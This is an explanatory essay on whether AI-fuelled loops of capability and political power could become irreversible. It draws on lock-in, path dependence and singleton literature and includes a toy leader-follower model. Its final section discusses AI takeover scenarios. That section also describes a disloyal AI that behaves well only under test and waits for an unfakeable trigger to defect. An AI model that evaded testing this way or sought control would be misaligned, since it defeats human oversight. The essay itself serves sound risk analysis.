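# When a feedback loop between AI capability and political power becomes irreversible

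## What it would mean for power gained through AI to become irreversible

In a feedback loop between AI capability and political power, a lead in AI brings an actor political power, which the actor uses to extend the lead. Power here means the ability to secure the outcomes one favours even when others resist, a definition that Stead and Hobbs adapt from the sociologist Max Weber in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* (2026). Writers on AI governance disagree about whether such a loop could ever reach a point where nobody could undo it, partly because they disagree about the evidence and partly because they use "irreversible" to describe quite different conditions.

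A country or company with the world's best AI systems can sell their work and earn more than its rivals. It can also use them to plan military operations, break into foreign networks, review more intercepted messages and camera footage than human analysts ever could, and give persuasive advice to officials and voters. The leader can use the resulting money and power to build better AI, which brings further gains. Money buys chips, data centres and researchers. A government can demand data that a private rival would have to buy, or deny chips to competitors abroad, and a firm with friends in government can lobby for licensing rules that it already meets and newcomers do not. Economists use the term increasing returns for a process in which each step along a path makes the next step along it more rewarding.

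The loop depends on turning one kind of power into another, which does not always work. *Extreme power concentration: a map and research directions*, a post on the forum LessWrong, uses the sociologist Michael Mann's division of power into ideological, economic, military and political. Each kind can be used to gain some of the others, as when a businessman funds a politician. But the post notes that they are usually rather independent; for example, a powerful FBI bureaucrat may struggle to become rich or famous. So a firm with the best AI in the world could still lose a dispute with a tax authority.

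### Who might hold on to power

A state is the most familiar candidate. Suppose a government's lead in AI lets it replace most of its police and soldiers with machines that obey the head of state. The ruler can then tax and repress without the officers who might have refused an order, and can spend the revenue on more chips. In *Extreme power concentration* (2025), a profile for the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, Rose Hadshar warns that armed forces might train military AI to be loyal to a particular official rather than to the law.

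Hadshar uses an invented company, Apex AI, to illustrate the case of a firm. In 2029 its systems learn to do AI research as well as human scientists. Rivals are only months behind, and the US government, afraid of China, puts all American AI development under one council. Apex uses its early lead to take three of the council's nine seats and to supply its security systems, data analysis and AI advisers. By 2032 AI companies provide most federal tax revenue. When the president proposes to block a merger that would give Apex 60% of the computing power behind American AI, the council's economic models predict collapse, and the proposal fails. Apex never seizes the government, but it supplies the information the government uses to make decisions, and each decision leaves Apex with more computing power.

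An AI system could also hold power with no person directing it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) describes how this could happen slowly, as institutions hand over one decision after another because the machines seem more capable or reliable. For example, a finance ministry might run all its budgets, purchases and audits through one family of AI agents. The minister would still sign the papers, but nobody on the staff could do the work without the agents, and the agents would order the hardware for their own successors. People would keep formal authority but lose the practical means to change course.

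### Loyal AI and the ways out of power

Much of the argument concerns artificial general intelligence, or AGI. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman define it in *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. They mean AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular person. It does not have to be superhuman.

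AGI may not be loyal, meaning that it may not reliably carry out the aims of whoever controls it, including the enforcement work that police, soldiers and officials now do. Nobody yet knows how to guarantee such loyalty. If developers never learn how and keep building stronger systems anyway, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think that AI systems with aims of their own may end up in charge. A failure of loyalty would therefore make a permanent dictatorship more likely to be run by AI than by humans.

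Entrenchment is a hold on power that is hard to remove but not necessarily permanent. Many rulers and companies have been entrenched, and most of them are gone. An exit route is a way in which entrenched power has been lost:

- Defeat abroad: a foreign army destroys the regime, as the Allies destroyed Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" after 12 years.
- Defection by insiders: generals, officials or directors turn on the leader, or stand aside while others do.
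- Mass revolt: so many people strike, disobey or fight that the regime can no longer govern.
- Failed succession: the leader ages or dies, and the heir cannot keep power or wants to do something else with it.
- Economic failure: the money for supporters runs out, or supporters lose faith because people elsewhere live better.
- Overtaking by a rival: another state or firm becomes richer, stronger or technically more advanced.
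- Break-up by law: a court, legislature or regulator splits the organisation or takes away its privileges.

A runaway lead can still be reversible. A lead runs away when feedback moves the leader ahead faster than followers can copy, buy or rediscover what the leader has. A firm might double its advantage every year even though a court could still break it up. Conversely, a dictator whose AI has stopped improving might be impossible to dislodge if it was already good enough to police the country. Evidence about how fast a lead is growing may therefore be of little use in judging whether anyone can still end it, and vice versa.

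### Three meanings of "irreversible"

In *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2020) describes the loss of humanity's potential as "getting locked into a bad set of futures". For Ord, something is locked in when key aspects of civilisation's future are almost impossible to change. He gave Andy Fitch of the Los Angeles Review of Books blog the example of "a world in chains", where a totalitarian regime has risen to global power and humanity may never be able to get out.

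Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman define lock-in by how likely different outcomes are, not by what anyone is able to do. A feature of the world becomes locked in at a certain time if its long-run form was notably uncertain before then and is much less uncertain afterwards, with far fewer possibilities still having a serious chance. The probabilities are those of an imaginary observer who has watched millions of civilisations like ours and knows how such situations tend to go, but who still cannot predict things like the weather.

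In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), William MacAskill, another philosopher, prefers the term "persistent path-dependence" to "lock-in", because "lock-in" suggests a state that nobody can leave, whereas some of the most worrying cases involve rulers who could change society but never will. He counts an event's effects as persistently path-dependent if history could easily have gone otherwise, if the effects are expected to last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's remaining life, and if they predictably change how good or bad the future is likely to be.

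The differences are easiest to see in an example. Suppose a dictator controls every army on Earth through loyal AI. She could disband the regime and bring back elections with one order, but she has no intention of giving it.

Under Ord's definition, whether a dictatorship is irreversible depends on whose ability to change it is being considered. Its several billion subjects would find it almost impossible to change, while the dictator could change it easily. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman reject the definition because it requires deciding which beings count and what options they have. They note that this is even harder for beings created to dislike certain changes. If the dictator died and left behind AI enforcers that had the power to dissolve the regime but were designed never to want to, it would be hard to say whether they were *able* to dissolve it.

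Under Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman's definition, whether the regime is locked in depends on how firmly the dictator intends to keep it. If the imaginary observer would give a 99% chance that she and her chosen order stay in place, the regime has been locked in since she took power. If she is wavering, and the observer sees even odds of her resigning within ten years, it is not locked in, even though her subjects are just as helpless. It might become locked in later if she programs her armies to ignore any future order to disband.

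MacAskill would count the seizure of power in both versions, because a dictator may well want to rule indefinitely, and he thinks the increased danger of that is clearly enough. It counts even though a world dictatorship leaves many futures open in principle, since the dictator might cede power or reflect at length on her values. A term this broad also covers events that few people would call irreversible. MacAskill's example is whether the United States or China comes to dominate the world after superintelligence arrives. The outcome could matter for the long run even if either country's form of government later changed dramatically.

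The last two definitions are close. MacAskill calls Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman's definition of lock-in the best one, and regards lock-in so defined as basically a large amount of predictable path-dependence. The more important difference is between definitions based on what people are able to do and definitions based on what will probably happen, since a situation can meet one kind without meeting the other. The subjects of the wavering dictator may well be free in ten years, but only if she changes her mind. A contented electorate might keep every means of removing its government and predictably never use them. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman concede that their definition does not distinguish a rash decision to fix society in one shape from a thoughtful society that remains open to changing its mind but is unlikely to do so.

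Applying Ord's wording requires specifying whose options matter. For a feedback loop between AI and power, the obvious choice is those outside it, such as citizens, rival states, competing firms and courts. It therefore seems clearest to call the loop irreversible when nobody outside it can break it any longer, and to reserve "lock-in" for a sharp and lasting drop in the range of outcomes that remain likely. Under these definitions, the wavering dictator's rule is irreversible but not locked in.

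### Decades, a lifetime, or as long as civilisation lasts

Writers use "permanent" to mean very different lengths of time. Power that lasts a few decades is ordinary by historical standards. The Aztec empire stood for about a century before the Spanish and their local allies conquered it. But decades are most of an adult life, and even a short reign can do harm that no later government can repair. According to 80,000 Hours, the Khmer Rouge killed a quarter of all Cambodians between 1975 and 1979.

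Even a leader who rules for life loses power at death, but it is unclear how much aging limits dictators' rule. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg, which found that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if people did not age. This suggests that most dictators lose power in some other way before old age would end their rule. Advanced AI might also extend a leader's rule beyond his death. MacAskill imagines Stalin in the 1950s training an AGI to imitate his personality closely and filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of it. That regime could persist indefinitely if no outsider interfered.

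The most extreme claims about irreversibility concern the whole future. Holden Karnofsky, in *Weak point in most important century*, uses "lock-in" for a condition in which things like who is in power stay fixed indefinitely, "plausibly for billions of years". Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman count a civilisation's values as locked in if the lock-in lasts at least millions of years, even if it ends before the civilisation does.

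A ruler can be very safe by political standards and still have no prospect of holding power permanently. For example, a regime with a 1% chance of falling in any given year has about a 74% chance of lasting thirty years and a 37% chance of lasting a century, but only about one chance in 23,000 of lasting a thousand years.

A regime can last far longer if its yearly risk of losing power keeps falling. MacAskill's term "lock-in escape velocity" describes a government that is very likely to hold power for 10 years, uses those years to make a further 20 very likely, then 40, and so on. If it has a 95% chance of getting through each stage, it has roughly a 42% chance of getting through 17 stages, which would take about 1.3 million years. In its first decade, this government's risk is about half a percent a year, which is not dramatically lower than that of the regime that almost certainly falls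 within a millennium. A ruler's present strength is therefore weak evidence of whether its power will last on the longest time scale, which depends on whether the ruler can keep cutting the risk, and for how long.

### Why concentrated power is not yet permanent power

Parts of the AI industry are already very concentrated. Stead and Hobbs report that Nvidia had 83% of the market for AI chips by value in the first quarter of 2026, that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes around 90% of the world's most advanced semiconductors, and that Amazon, Microsoft and Google together control over two-thirds of the world's AI computing power. These figures measure the companies' current lead, not whether rivals could design competing chips, governments could pay for their own factories, or courts could break up a company. Stead and Hobbs treat entrenchment as a separate part of their definition of extreme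 power concentration. AI must first bring an actor power, the actor must use that power to disempower a majority of people, and the result must then become so embedded that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it.

Sienicki and Sienicki argue that concentration of power alone does not establish permanent disempowerment, and that anyone who predicts permanent disempowerment has to explain why the available means of correction would fail. They add that a society's failure to recover by a certain date does not show that it never will, so a claim of permanence must also explain why recovery would stay out of reach. This is a fair demand, and many warnings about AI and power do not meet it.

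The 80,000 Hours profile sketches how power gained through AI could become irreversible. If machines do all the economic and military work, strikes and uprisings would no longer be effective. A government run by AI could preserve a dictator's values after the dictator's death, and a single world power would have no foreign enemies. The profile also gives reasons why power might stay dispersed. Automating AI research may speed up progress less than expected, so that no developer keeps a large lead. People who hold power today, including voters, will fight to keep it. Would-be dictators may also hesitate to rely on AI that could turn against them.

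To show that a loop has become irreversible, one would have to explain why every exit route is closed, since a challenger needs only one. But defection, revolt and legal break-up all ultimately rely on armed people who might refuse an order, so a ruler who replaced those people with loyal AI could close all three routes at once.

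## How increasing returns lock in an outcome, and what unlocks it

If everybody on an island bought a car at about the same time and there were no rule about which side of the road to use, each driver would be safer on the side that most others used. If one side got ahead by chance, everyone would soon end up on it. The economist W. Brian Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, suggests that a dog running into the road might determine which side that is. Afterwards, no driver could change the side by switching alone, even if everyone would have been better off on the other one.

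Increasing returns alone make the outcome on the island hard to leave. Nobody there has seized power or is trying to keep anyone else in place. A feedback loop between AI and political power would have the same basic mechanism, but the leader would also be working to keep things as they are.

### The Polya urn

The Polya urn is a simple mathematical example of increasing returns. An urn holds one red ball and one black ball. Someone draws a ball without looking, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats this until the urn is full. *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics* (Pierson, 2000) notes that filling the urn this way 100 times would probably produce 100 different mixtures.

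Within any one trial, however, the mixture settles down. If the first draw is red, the red share rises from 50% to 67%, but once the urn holds 500 balls of each colour, a red draw raises it from 50% to only 50.05%. A quarter of trials start with three reds in a row, which leaves the urn 80% red. On average, those urns are still 80% red at the end. This process is path dependent, meaning that the outcome depends on the order of earlier events, some of them small or accidental.

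Suppose an outsider wants to restore an even mixture by adding black balls. If the urn holds 8 red balls and 2 black ones, she needs 6. If she waits until it holds 800 red and 200 black, she needs 600. The proportions are the same, but the exit cost, meaning what challengers must spend or risk to move a society off its present path, is a hundred times higher. Pierson describes increasing returns in these terms, with each step raising the cost of switching to an alternative that was once plausible.

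### Two technologies and two kinds of adopter

In the urn, black never disappears and the mixture can settle at any proportion, but many real contests end with one winner. Arthur's model shows how one option can win even when people disagree about which is better.

Two new technologies, A and B, compete to replace an old one. Each person must choose between them when their old machine wears out, and then keeps what they chose. There are two types of people, R-agents, who prefer A, and S-agents, who prefer B. The types are equally common and arrive in random order. Suppose that before anyone has adopted either technology, an R-agent values A at 10 and B at 8, and an S-agent values A at 8 and B at 11. Each adopter of a technology then adds 0.1 to its value for later adopters, perhaps because the makers learn from experience.

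At first R-agents choose A and S-agents choose B. A's lead (its adopters minus B's) therefore follows a random walk, going up or down by one with each arrival as if by coin toss. If A gets 30 ahead, its extra adopters are worth 3 to a newcomer, which cancels the S-agents' preference for B. Beyond that point both types choose A, and its lead can only grow. If B gets 20 ahead, its extra adopters are worth 2, which cancels the R-agents' preference for A, and both types then choose B. The leads of plus 30 and minus 20 are absorbing barriers, because a walk that reaches either one never comes back.

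Each step is as likely to go up as down, so the average lead over many runs stays at zero. If A wins with probability *p*, then 30*p* − 20(1 − *p*) = 0, so *p* = 0.4. On average, 600 people choose before the walk reaches a barrier.

B is better for this population as a whole. Its average value is 9.5, against 9 for A, leaving aside the bonus for earlier adopters. Yet A takes the whole market four times in ten. An observer who knew everyone's preferences could calculate those odds but could not predict the winner, because that depends on whose machines happen to wear out first.

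Rescuing B gets more expensive the longer one waits. A lead of 130 adopters adds 13 to A's value over B for a newcomer. An S-agent's preference for B offsets 3 of that, so she will choose B only for a subsidy of more than 10.

| A's lead | Subsidy an S-agent must exceed to choose B | Subsidy an R-agent must exceed to choose B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 2 |
| 20 | none | 4 |
| 80 | 5 | 10 |
| 130 | 10 | 15 |
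| 230 | 20 | 25 |

The total cost rises faster than these figures imply. At the very start, a sponsor could ensure that B won by paying R-agents to choose it until B led by 20, at a total cost of about 10. Once A led by 130, the sponsor would have to pay both types, since R-agents would otherwise keep choosing A and the lead would fluctuate instead of steadily shrinking. Cutting A's lead to 30 would cost about 750, and A would still be the strong favourite. Cutting it to 30 from 230 would cost about 2,500.

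Arthur argues that the timing of government intervention is critical. A government with a clear favourite should support it from the outset. Later, a small subsidy to the losing technology achieves nothing, while a large one may drive out the winner, so a government that wants to keep both in use is balancing on a "razor-edge". A state that wanted several AI developers of roughly equal strength would face the same problem if it waited until one was far ahead.

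Economists have found increasing returns in many places besides machines. Pierson takes four sources of increasing returns from Arthur's later work: large set-up costs, learning through use, the benefits of doing what others do, and expectations about who will win. Suppose a government pays one company a great deal to install AI agents in its tax office. The agents improve as they handle more tax returns, and banks and accountants adapt their software to work with them. Other companies stop bidding for the contract because they expect to lose. After ten years the original choice may be very hard to undo, even if the company was only slightly better than its competitors at first.

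### When both options survive

Increasing returns do not always produce a single winner. Arthur points out that both technologies can share the market if returns level off as adoption grows. Suppose that in the example only the first ten adopters of each technology added to its value. Neither technology could then gain an advantage of more than 1 from its popularity, which is too little to overcome either group's preference. R-agents would keep buying A and S-agents would keep buying B, so each technology would end up with about half the market.

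With diminishing returns, a technology becomes less attractive as more people adopt it. Hydroelectric power, for example, gets more expensive as engineers use up the best sites for dams, which makes other ways of generating electricity more competitive. In Arthur's model, diminishing returns make the barriers reflecting. Whenever one technology gets too far ahead, everyone prefers the other, and the lead shrinks.

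Arthur also assumes that nobody owns either technology or tries to influence the contest, which is plainly untrue of AI. For the loop between AI and power, the corresponding question is whether each gain in a leader's capability brings as much extra power as the last. If a slight lead over its neighbour in AI already lets a state do nearly everything a large lead would, the returns have levelled off. They would also level off if chips and electricity became so scarce that the leader would lose more than it gained from further progress. The measured gaps between AI developers are one kind of evidence on whether returns are levelling off.

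### The dispute over QWERTY

The most famous alleged case of lock-in is the QWERTY keyboard. Christopher Sholes arrived at the layout in 1873 while trying to stop his typewriter's type bars from jamming. The economic historian Paul David argued in 1985 that QWERTY prevailed because typing schools first taught eight-finger touch typing on QWERTY machines. Offices bought the machines that trained typists could use, which gave the next typists a reason to learn the same layout. The jamming problem soon disappeared, but QWERTY stayed, and a rival keyboard August Dvorak introduced in the 1930s never gained more than a small following.

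*The Fable of the Keys*, by the economists Liebowitz and Margolis (1990), re-examines the typing experiments and finds virtually no evidence that QWERTY was worse. In *Path Dependence*, Liebowitz and Margolis (1998) point out a conflict of interest in a US Navy study that seemed to show Dvorak's keyboard was far superior: Lieutenant Commander August Dvorak supervised it. They also cite three ergonomic studies in which typists were 2.3%, 5% and 6.2% faster on his layout, which they regard as no clear advantage.

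The economist Neil Kay (2011), in *Separating Myth from Probability*, draws the opposite conclusion from the same three figures. In a competitive market even a small advantage should normally be enough to win, so something must have kept the better keyboard from winning. Kay also finds that if Sholes had assigned letters to rows at random, the chance of getting all the letters of "typewriter" into the top letter row would have been about 1 in 5,000, and that QWERTY was about as good a solution to the jamming problem as its designers could have hoped for. On this evidence QWERTY was a sensible choice that outlived its purpose, which is still path dependence even though the market didn't pick a bad product by accident.

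Liebowitz and Margolis, in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, also make a more general objection, that people can see a bad lock-in coming. In another of Arthur's examples, A is worth 10 to its first adopter and B only 4, but B improves three times as fast. People who look only at today's value all choose A, although with a hundred adopters A would be worth 20 and B 34. Liebowitz and Margolis reply that early adopters will choose B if they expect a hundred others to follow. If someone owns B, through a patent for example, the owner can sell it below cost at first and recover the money later. Liebowitz and Margolis therefore expect somebody to profit by preventing the lock-in.

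Their best example is the video recorder. Sony's Betamax went on sale in 1975 and had the American market almost to itself for nearly two years. The rival VHS system used a larger cassette, which could hold a longer recording. When the American company RCA began selling a four-hour VHS machine in the summer of 1977, VHS overtook Betamax in the United States within months, despite Betamax's head start. Buyers could still switch easily because film rental was not yet important. The economic historian Douglas Puffert, in *Path Dependence*, cites research showing that it became important only once VHS was well ahead. After that, shops stocked more films for the more popular system, and Sony eventually withdrew Betamax.

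Arthur (1989) found in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* that rational expectations about what others will choose can also strengthen the tendency to lock in. If everyone expects technology A to win, each person has a reason to buy it now. And, as Puffert points out, people often have little idea how a new technology will develop.

The sceptics also ask why, if QWERTY is so bad, a company with 3,000 typists has not switched. David (1999), in *At last, a remedy for chronic QWERTY-skepticism!*, calls this test circular, because it assumes that markets would correct any failure and then treats the absence of a correction as proof that there was no failure. What is profitable for one firm may differ from what would be profitable for everyone together. *QWERTY, Lock-In and Path Dependence*, a set of online notes first written in 1995, explains that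 a firm that switches alone bears the cost of the change and loses the benefits of using what everybody else uses.

Liebowitz and Margolis seem to be right that the Dvorak keyboard's advantage is modest, and Puffert accepts that retraining would probably cost more than it was worth. But their standard for harmful lock-in is demanding. They count an outcome as inefficient only if there is, or was, a feasible way to improve on it that would be worth all the costs of the change. That test is reasonable for deciding whether a market has failed, but much less useful for deciding whether people can escape from a ruler. If removing a dictator would take a civil war, leaving him in place might count as efficient even though his subjects would still be stuck with him.

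Britain's coal wagons show that escaping lock-in can require a change in ownership and control. The railways used small, antiquated wagons until the middle of the twentieth century. Puffert cites the historian Peter Scott's estimate that larger, modern wagons would have cut operating costs by about 56%. Other researchers have defended the small wagons as suited to small deliveries, though Scott found that few customers benefited from such deliveries. Many of the wagons belonged to the collieries, and the law required the railways either to carry them at set rates or to pay compensation. No railway could gain much by acting alone. The small wagons disappeared only after the state had nationalised both the railways and the mines.

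### Why politics corrects itself less well

The state could break the deadlock over the wagons when the market could not. It is harder to see who would break one when the state itself is what people need to change. Liebowitz and Margolis largely concede this point. Where a government or army controls the proceeds of production, those who would gain from a better system cannot sign an enforceable contract to buy out the despots, so "suboptimal solutions might have considerable permanence," they write.

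Pierson builds on this difference. Even if Liebowitz and Margolis are right about firms, he argues, politics has four features that make increasing returns common:

- Political action is collective. A worker with a bad boss can look for another job, but a citizen with a bad government usually needs thousands of others to act as well. People hesitate to join a new party or a revolt unless they expect it to succeed.
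- Politics is full of institutions that bind everyone, including those who object. People build careers, skills and organisations around the existing rules, so changing them becomes more expensive.
- Those who hold authority can use it to gain more. This is the feature that matters most for a loop between AI and power.
- Politics is complicated and hard to observe. There is no equivalent of a price or a profit figure to show that a policy has failed, and voters may blame the wrong people when it does.

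Some of the resulting stability is easy to measure. Pierson cites a study by Theda Skocpol of American voluntary associations that had at some point enrolled more than 1% of the population, or half that for groups open to only one sex. Of the 40 founded before 1900, 19 stayed above that threshold for at least 50 years, and 10 were still above it at the end of the twentieth century.

Once politics has gone down a bad path, the usual means of correction are weak. A badly run company may lose its customers to a competitor, but few governments face a rival that can take over their citizens. Politicians also tend to care more about the next election than about the distant future. In 1981 David Stockman, Ronald Reagan's budget director, declined to spend political capital on the long-term finances of Social Security because they would be "some other guy's problem" in 2010. And politicians often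 make rules hard to change so that their opponents cannot undo them after winning office. The US Constitution, for example, requires several supermajorities for an amendment.

In Arthur's model, each adopter adds 0.1 to the value of a technology, whether or not it is ahead. In politics, the winner can use its authority to change that amount and so gain more authority. Suppose A's adopters, once they had a small lead, could vote to double the bonus for choosing A and to fine anyone who chose B. Their lead would become permanent far sooner. Pierson argues that minor differences in political resources can widen dramatically in this way, as those in office rewrite the rules that determine who gets into office. Open conflict may even become rarer as power becomes extremely unequal, because the weaker side learns that there is no point in fighting.

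Authority can also be used to leave a path, as it was with the coal wagons. Pierson's example is Britain's move to metric measures, which the government could coordinate much more easily than millions of separate buyers and sellers could. He warns against expecting too much from authority, since this switch was fairly cheap and nobody powerful stood to lose much. A government that benefits from a lock-in has less reason to end it.

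Pierson nevertheless finds the idea of a permanently frozen society hardly credible. He argues that change continues within limits until something "erodes or swamps" whatever has been keeping the arrangement in place. People trying to end a lock-in can therefore find out what reproduces it and look for events that could interrupt that process. But he bases this view on institutions run by people, who can die, change their minds or refuse to cooperate, so it is weaker evidence about institutions that might not need them.

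### A model of a leader and a follower

A small model helps distinguish a lead that keeps growing from one that nobody can reverse. The model and its numbers are invented for illustration, not taken from the literature.

Let *r* be the leader's AI capability divided by the follower's, so that an *r* of 1.2 means the leader is 20% ahead. Let *c* be the strength of the feedback from lead to growth, and let *d* be the catch-up rate, the speed at which the follower closes the gap. Feedback adds *c*(*r* − 1) to the leader's yearly growth rate, and catch-up adds *d*(*r* − 1) to the follower's. The ratio then changes at the rate

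*r*(*r* − 1)(*c* − *d*).

The lead keeps growing if *c* is larger than *d*, shrinks if *d* is larger, and stays the same if they are equal.

If *c* is 0.3 a year and *d* is 0.2, a lead of 1.2 grows to only about 1.8 in the first ten years, then reaches 3 in less than four more, or about 14 years in all. If a court then orders the leader to license its designs to everyone, and this raises *d* to 0.4, *c* minus *d* changes from 0.1 to -0.1. The lead then retraces its path and returns to 1.2 after another 14 years. The lead was a runaway one for the first 14 years, but it was reversible throughout because the court could have acted at any time.

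If the court had chosen a weaker remedy that raised *d* only to 0.25, the lead would have kept growing, but at half the speed. To shrink the lead, outsiders have to get *d* above *c*, either by helping followers catch up or by weakening the feedback. They could weaken it, for example, by barring the leader from government contracts or taxing its profits heavily.

The model is too simple. With *c* at 0.3 and *d* at 0.2, the lead would become infinite about four years after reaching 3, so in reality the feedback would have to weaken at some point, as in Arthur's case of returns that level off. The model also tracks only the lead in AI and leaves out the leader's hold on power at home.

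The model's most important omission is the exit cost. In the model, a lead of 10 takes only about three years longer to undo than a lead of 3, because *d* can be changed freely. Arthur's subsidies and Pierson's account of authority both suggest that changing it would get harder as the lead grew. A leader with enough political power could set *c* and *d* itself by appointing the judges who would hear the case, banning rivals from hiring its staff, or cutting off the follower's supply of chips.

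The lead is running away if *c* is greater than *d*, but it becomes irreversible only when nobody outside the loop can still change *c* or *d* by enough to make it shrink.

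## The case that a dominant ruler with loyal AI could stay in power for good

The most ambitious argument for permanent power starts with a ruler who has already outgrown every rival and has loyal AI doing the work of her soldiers, police and officials. Rulers without serious rivals have still lost power, but Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that AGI could remove the usual reasons. Their argument builds on the older idea of a world with a single authority at the top and on an earlier study of why totalitarian regimes did not last.

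### A world with nobody outside

In *What is a Singleton?* (2005), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines a "singleton" as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. This agency can prevent any internal or external threat to its supremacy, and can control important matters such as taxes and the division of territory. A singleton could be a dictatorship, but it could also be a democratic world republic or a superintelligent machine that kept the peace so discreetly that people hardly noticed it.

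Bostrom saw advantages in a singleton, such as an end to arms races. But if a singleton turns out badly, the whole civilisation does too. When one country among many adopts a ruinous economic system, its people can leave, its neighbours can overtake or invade it, and reformers can point to better examples abroad. None of this can happen under a bad singleton. Bostrom thought that whoever gained a decisive lead in AI might create a singleton by stopping everyone else from catching up. The singleton might then be "perpetually stable" if surveillance and mind control were good enough to prevent challenges from within.

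In a 2005 post on Econlib, the economist Bryan Caplan asked whether totalitarian regimes were short-lived by nature or by accident. He answered in "The Totalitarian Threat", a chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), that they could have lasted much longer, but that none solved the problem of succession. Stalin and Mao both ruled until they died, but Khrushchev then freed most of Stalin's slave labourers, Deng Xiaoping in effect privatised farming, and Gorbachev's moderate reforms got out of control.

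Caplan argues that these regimes changed because their new leaders were no longer willing to accept the hardship their policies caused. This was largely because senior officials had seen for themselves that people in freer countries were richer and happier. He rejects the common view that the policies had become unsustainable, since Communist rule was very secure while millions starved, and reform came when conditions were comparatively good. A regime can isolate itself, as North Korea has, but then it falls behind, and in the long run its neighbours become strong enough to remove it. A totalitarian world government would not face this dilemma. Its officials would have no better country to compare it with, and it could stagnate for centuries without a rival overtaking it.

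Caplan thought the main danger to totalitarian regimes came from secret sceptics near the top of the party, not open dissidents, so he did not expect better surveillance to make these regimes last longer. He worried more about brain scans that could expose the sceptics, genetic engineering that could breed them out, and medicine that could keep a dictator alive. Loyal AI would solve the problem of sceptics more directly, because the ruler would no longer need to fill the top jobs with people.

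### How AI could preserve a ruler's wishes

Suppose the head of a world government wants it to follow her founding charter forever. A written charter cannot answer every question. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman point out that nobody can find out what the Bible's writers would have thought about the moral problems of new technologies, because they did not record enough of their views. To leave a fuller record, the ruler could train an AI on the charter, discuss difficult cases with it at length, and give it a huge collection of her own opinions. If engineers learned to run a detailed copy of a human brain on a computer, she could store a copy of herself. A later official unsure how the charter applied could start up the AI or the copy and ask.

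She then has to protect that mind from decay. Digital data can survive damage if the regime keeps several copies and regularly resets each bit to the value most copies hold. Suppose each copy of a bit has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being corrupted between repairs, independently of the others. With three copies, the majority is wrong about 3 times in a million, with five about once in 100 million, and with seven about once in 29 billion. More efficient error-correcting codes achieve the same reliability with much less storage.

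A similar method protects calculations from errors. A computer can do each step several times on different hardware and carry forward the most common answer. The number of repetitions each step needs rises with the logarithm of the calculation's length, so going from a million steps to a trillion only doubles it.

An earthquake could still destroy every copy in one building, so the ruler would keep copies all over the world. Only a global disaster or a deliberate attack could then destroy them all. Ord puts the risk of a natural disaster that kills everyone or ends civilisation for good at about 1 in 10,000 this century. Asteroids and supervolcanoes threaten the whole world mainly by blocking the sunlight that crops need, but losing sunlight would matter little to machines running on nuclear power.

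Keeping working AI loyal is harder than keeping the stored mind intact, because working AI has to learn, and what it learns may change its goals. Human values seem to be closely connected to habits and intuitions that experience can alter, and the same might be true of AGI.

After running a province for ten years, an AI governor might come to believe that the charter is cruel. The regime could start up a fresh copy of the original mind and show it a summary of the governor's reasoning. If the copy is sure the governor has broken a rule that the original mind never wanted broken, the regime can reset the governor to an earlier state. For important decisions, the regime could start up many copies, tell them the facts in different orders, and let them argue and vote. MacAskill compares this to summoning the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution, instead of relying on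 the Supreme Court. In routine jobs, the regime could reset its AIs so often that they had little time to drift.

If the copies still disagreed about an argument however long they discussed it, a cautious regime could choose a safe option and keep its AI away from that argument in future. At the extreme, it could halt all philosophy or even all technological progress. A charter that contradicted itself could survive this way, as long as the regime stopped anyone from finding the contradiction.

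The regime would also have to catch AI that behaves well only when it suspects a test. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that testers at least as capable as the AI could find and remove whatever might give a test away. But testers cannot fake every situation. For example, a disloyal AI could wait until it saw the factors of a number so large that nobody knew how to factor it, because it could check the factors immediately but no tester could produce them. The regime might therefore supervise its AI especially closely in such unprecedented situations, or try to read the AI's intentions from its internal computations. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think it more likely than not, though with significant uncertainty, that a regime willing to devote enough resources could eventually build AI transparent enough for its intentions to be read this way.

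### Enforcement without people

Once loyal AI does every essential job, people cannot bring the regime down by refusing to work. They would have to attack it, and the regime could afford to have AI watch them. In 2022 it cost about $10 an hour to rent eight A100 chips, which together probably matched or exceeded the computing power of a human brain. At that price, using one AI to watch one person around the clock would cost about $88,000 a year. Computing has historically become 6 to 300 times cheaper each decade. At the slowest rate, the annual cost would fall to about $2,400 after twenty years, although today's chips are approaching physical limits.

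Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman doubt that a regime would need to watch everyone so closely. It would have to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction or a rival power, and from leaving for parts of space it did not control, where they could grow into a threat. It could probably let them say what they liked, because its enforcers would not be open to persuasion. They are most unsure about cybersecurity, because a hack of such a centralised system might do damage worldwide.

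A democracy could use the same methods. AI enforcers could put down any coup or revolution while obeying the result of every election, so voting would be the only way to change the system.

### Why past rulers fell

No government has lasted anywhere near a million years. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman do not consider this strong evidence against their argument, because they think each of the main sources of instability could disappear.

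A world government would face no threat from foreign powers, which have toppled some governments by invading and changed others just by arriving. Japan, for example, almost completely suppressed the use of guns during its isolation, but re-equipped itself with them after an American fleet arrived in 1853.

Ageing and death would stop mattering because AI does not age, and copies in many places would protect it from accidents and assassins. Medicine might also stop human ageing, though Sandberg's analysis suggests this would lengthen the average dictator's rule only slightly. Caplan, by contrast, considers succession by far the biggest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and China. Both could be right, since a party can stay in power for decades after its leader dies and still abandon his policies.

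New technology has often changed which values succeed. Farming brought people together in larger groups and so favoured hierarchy, and the printing press helped Protestantism spread. These upheavals would end at technological maturity, when no major technology is left to invent. They might stop threatening the ruler sooner. If she controls nearly all the AI and weapons, an invention is unlikely to give a powerless group enough of an advantage to defeat her.

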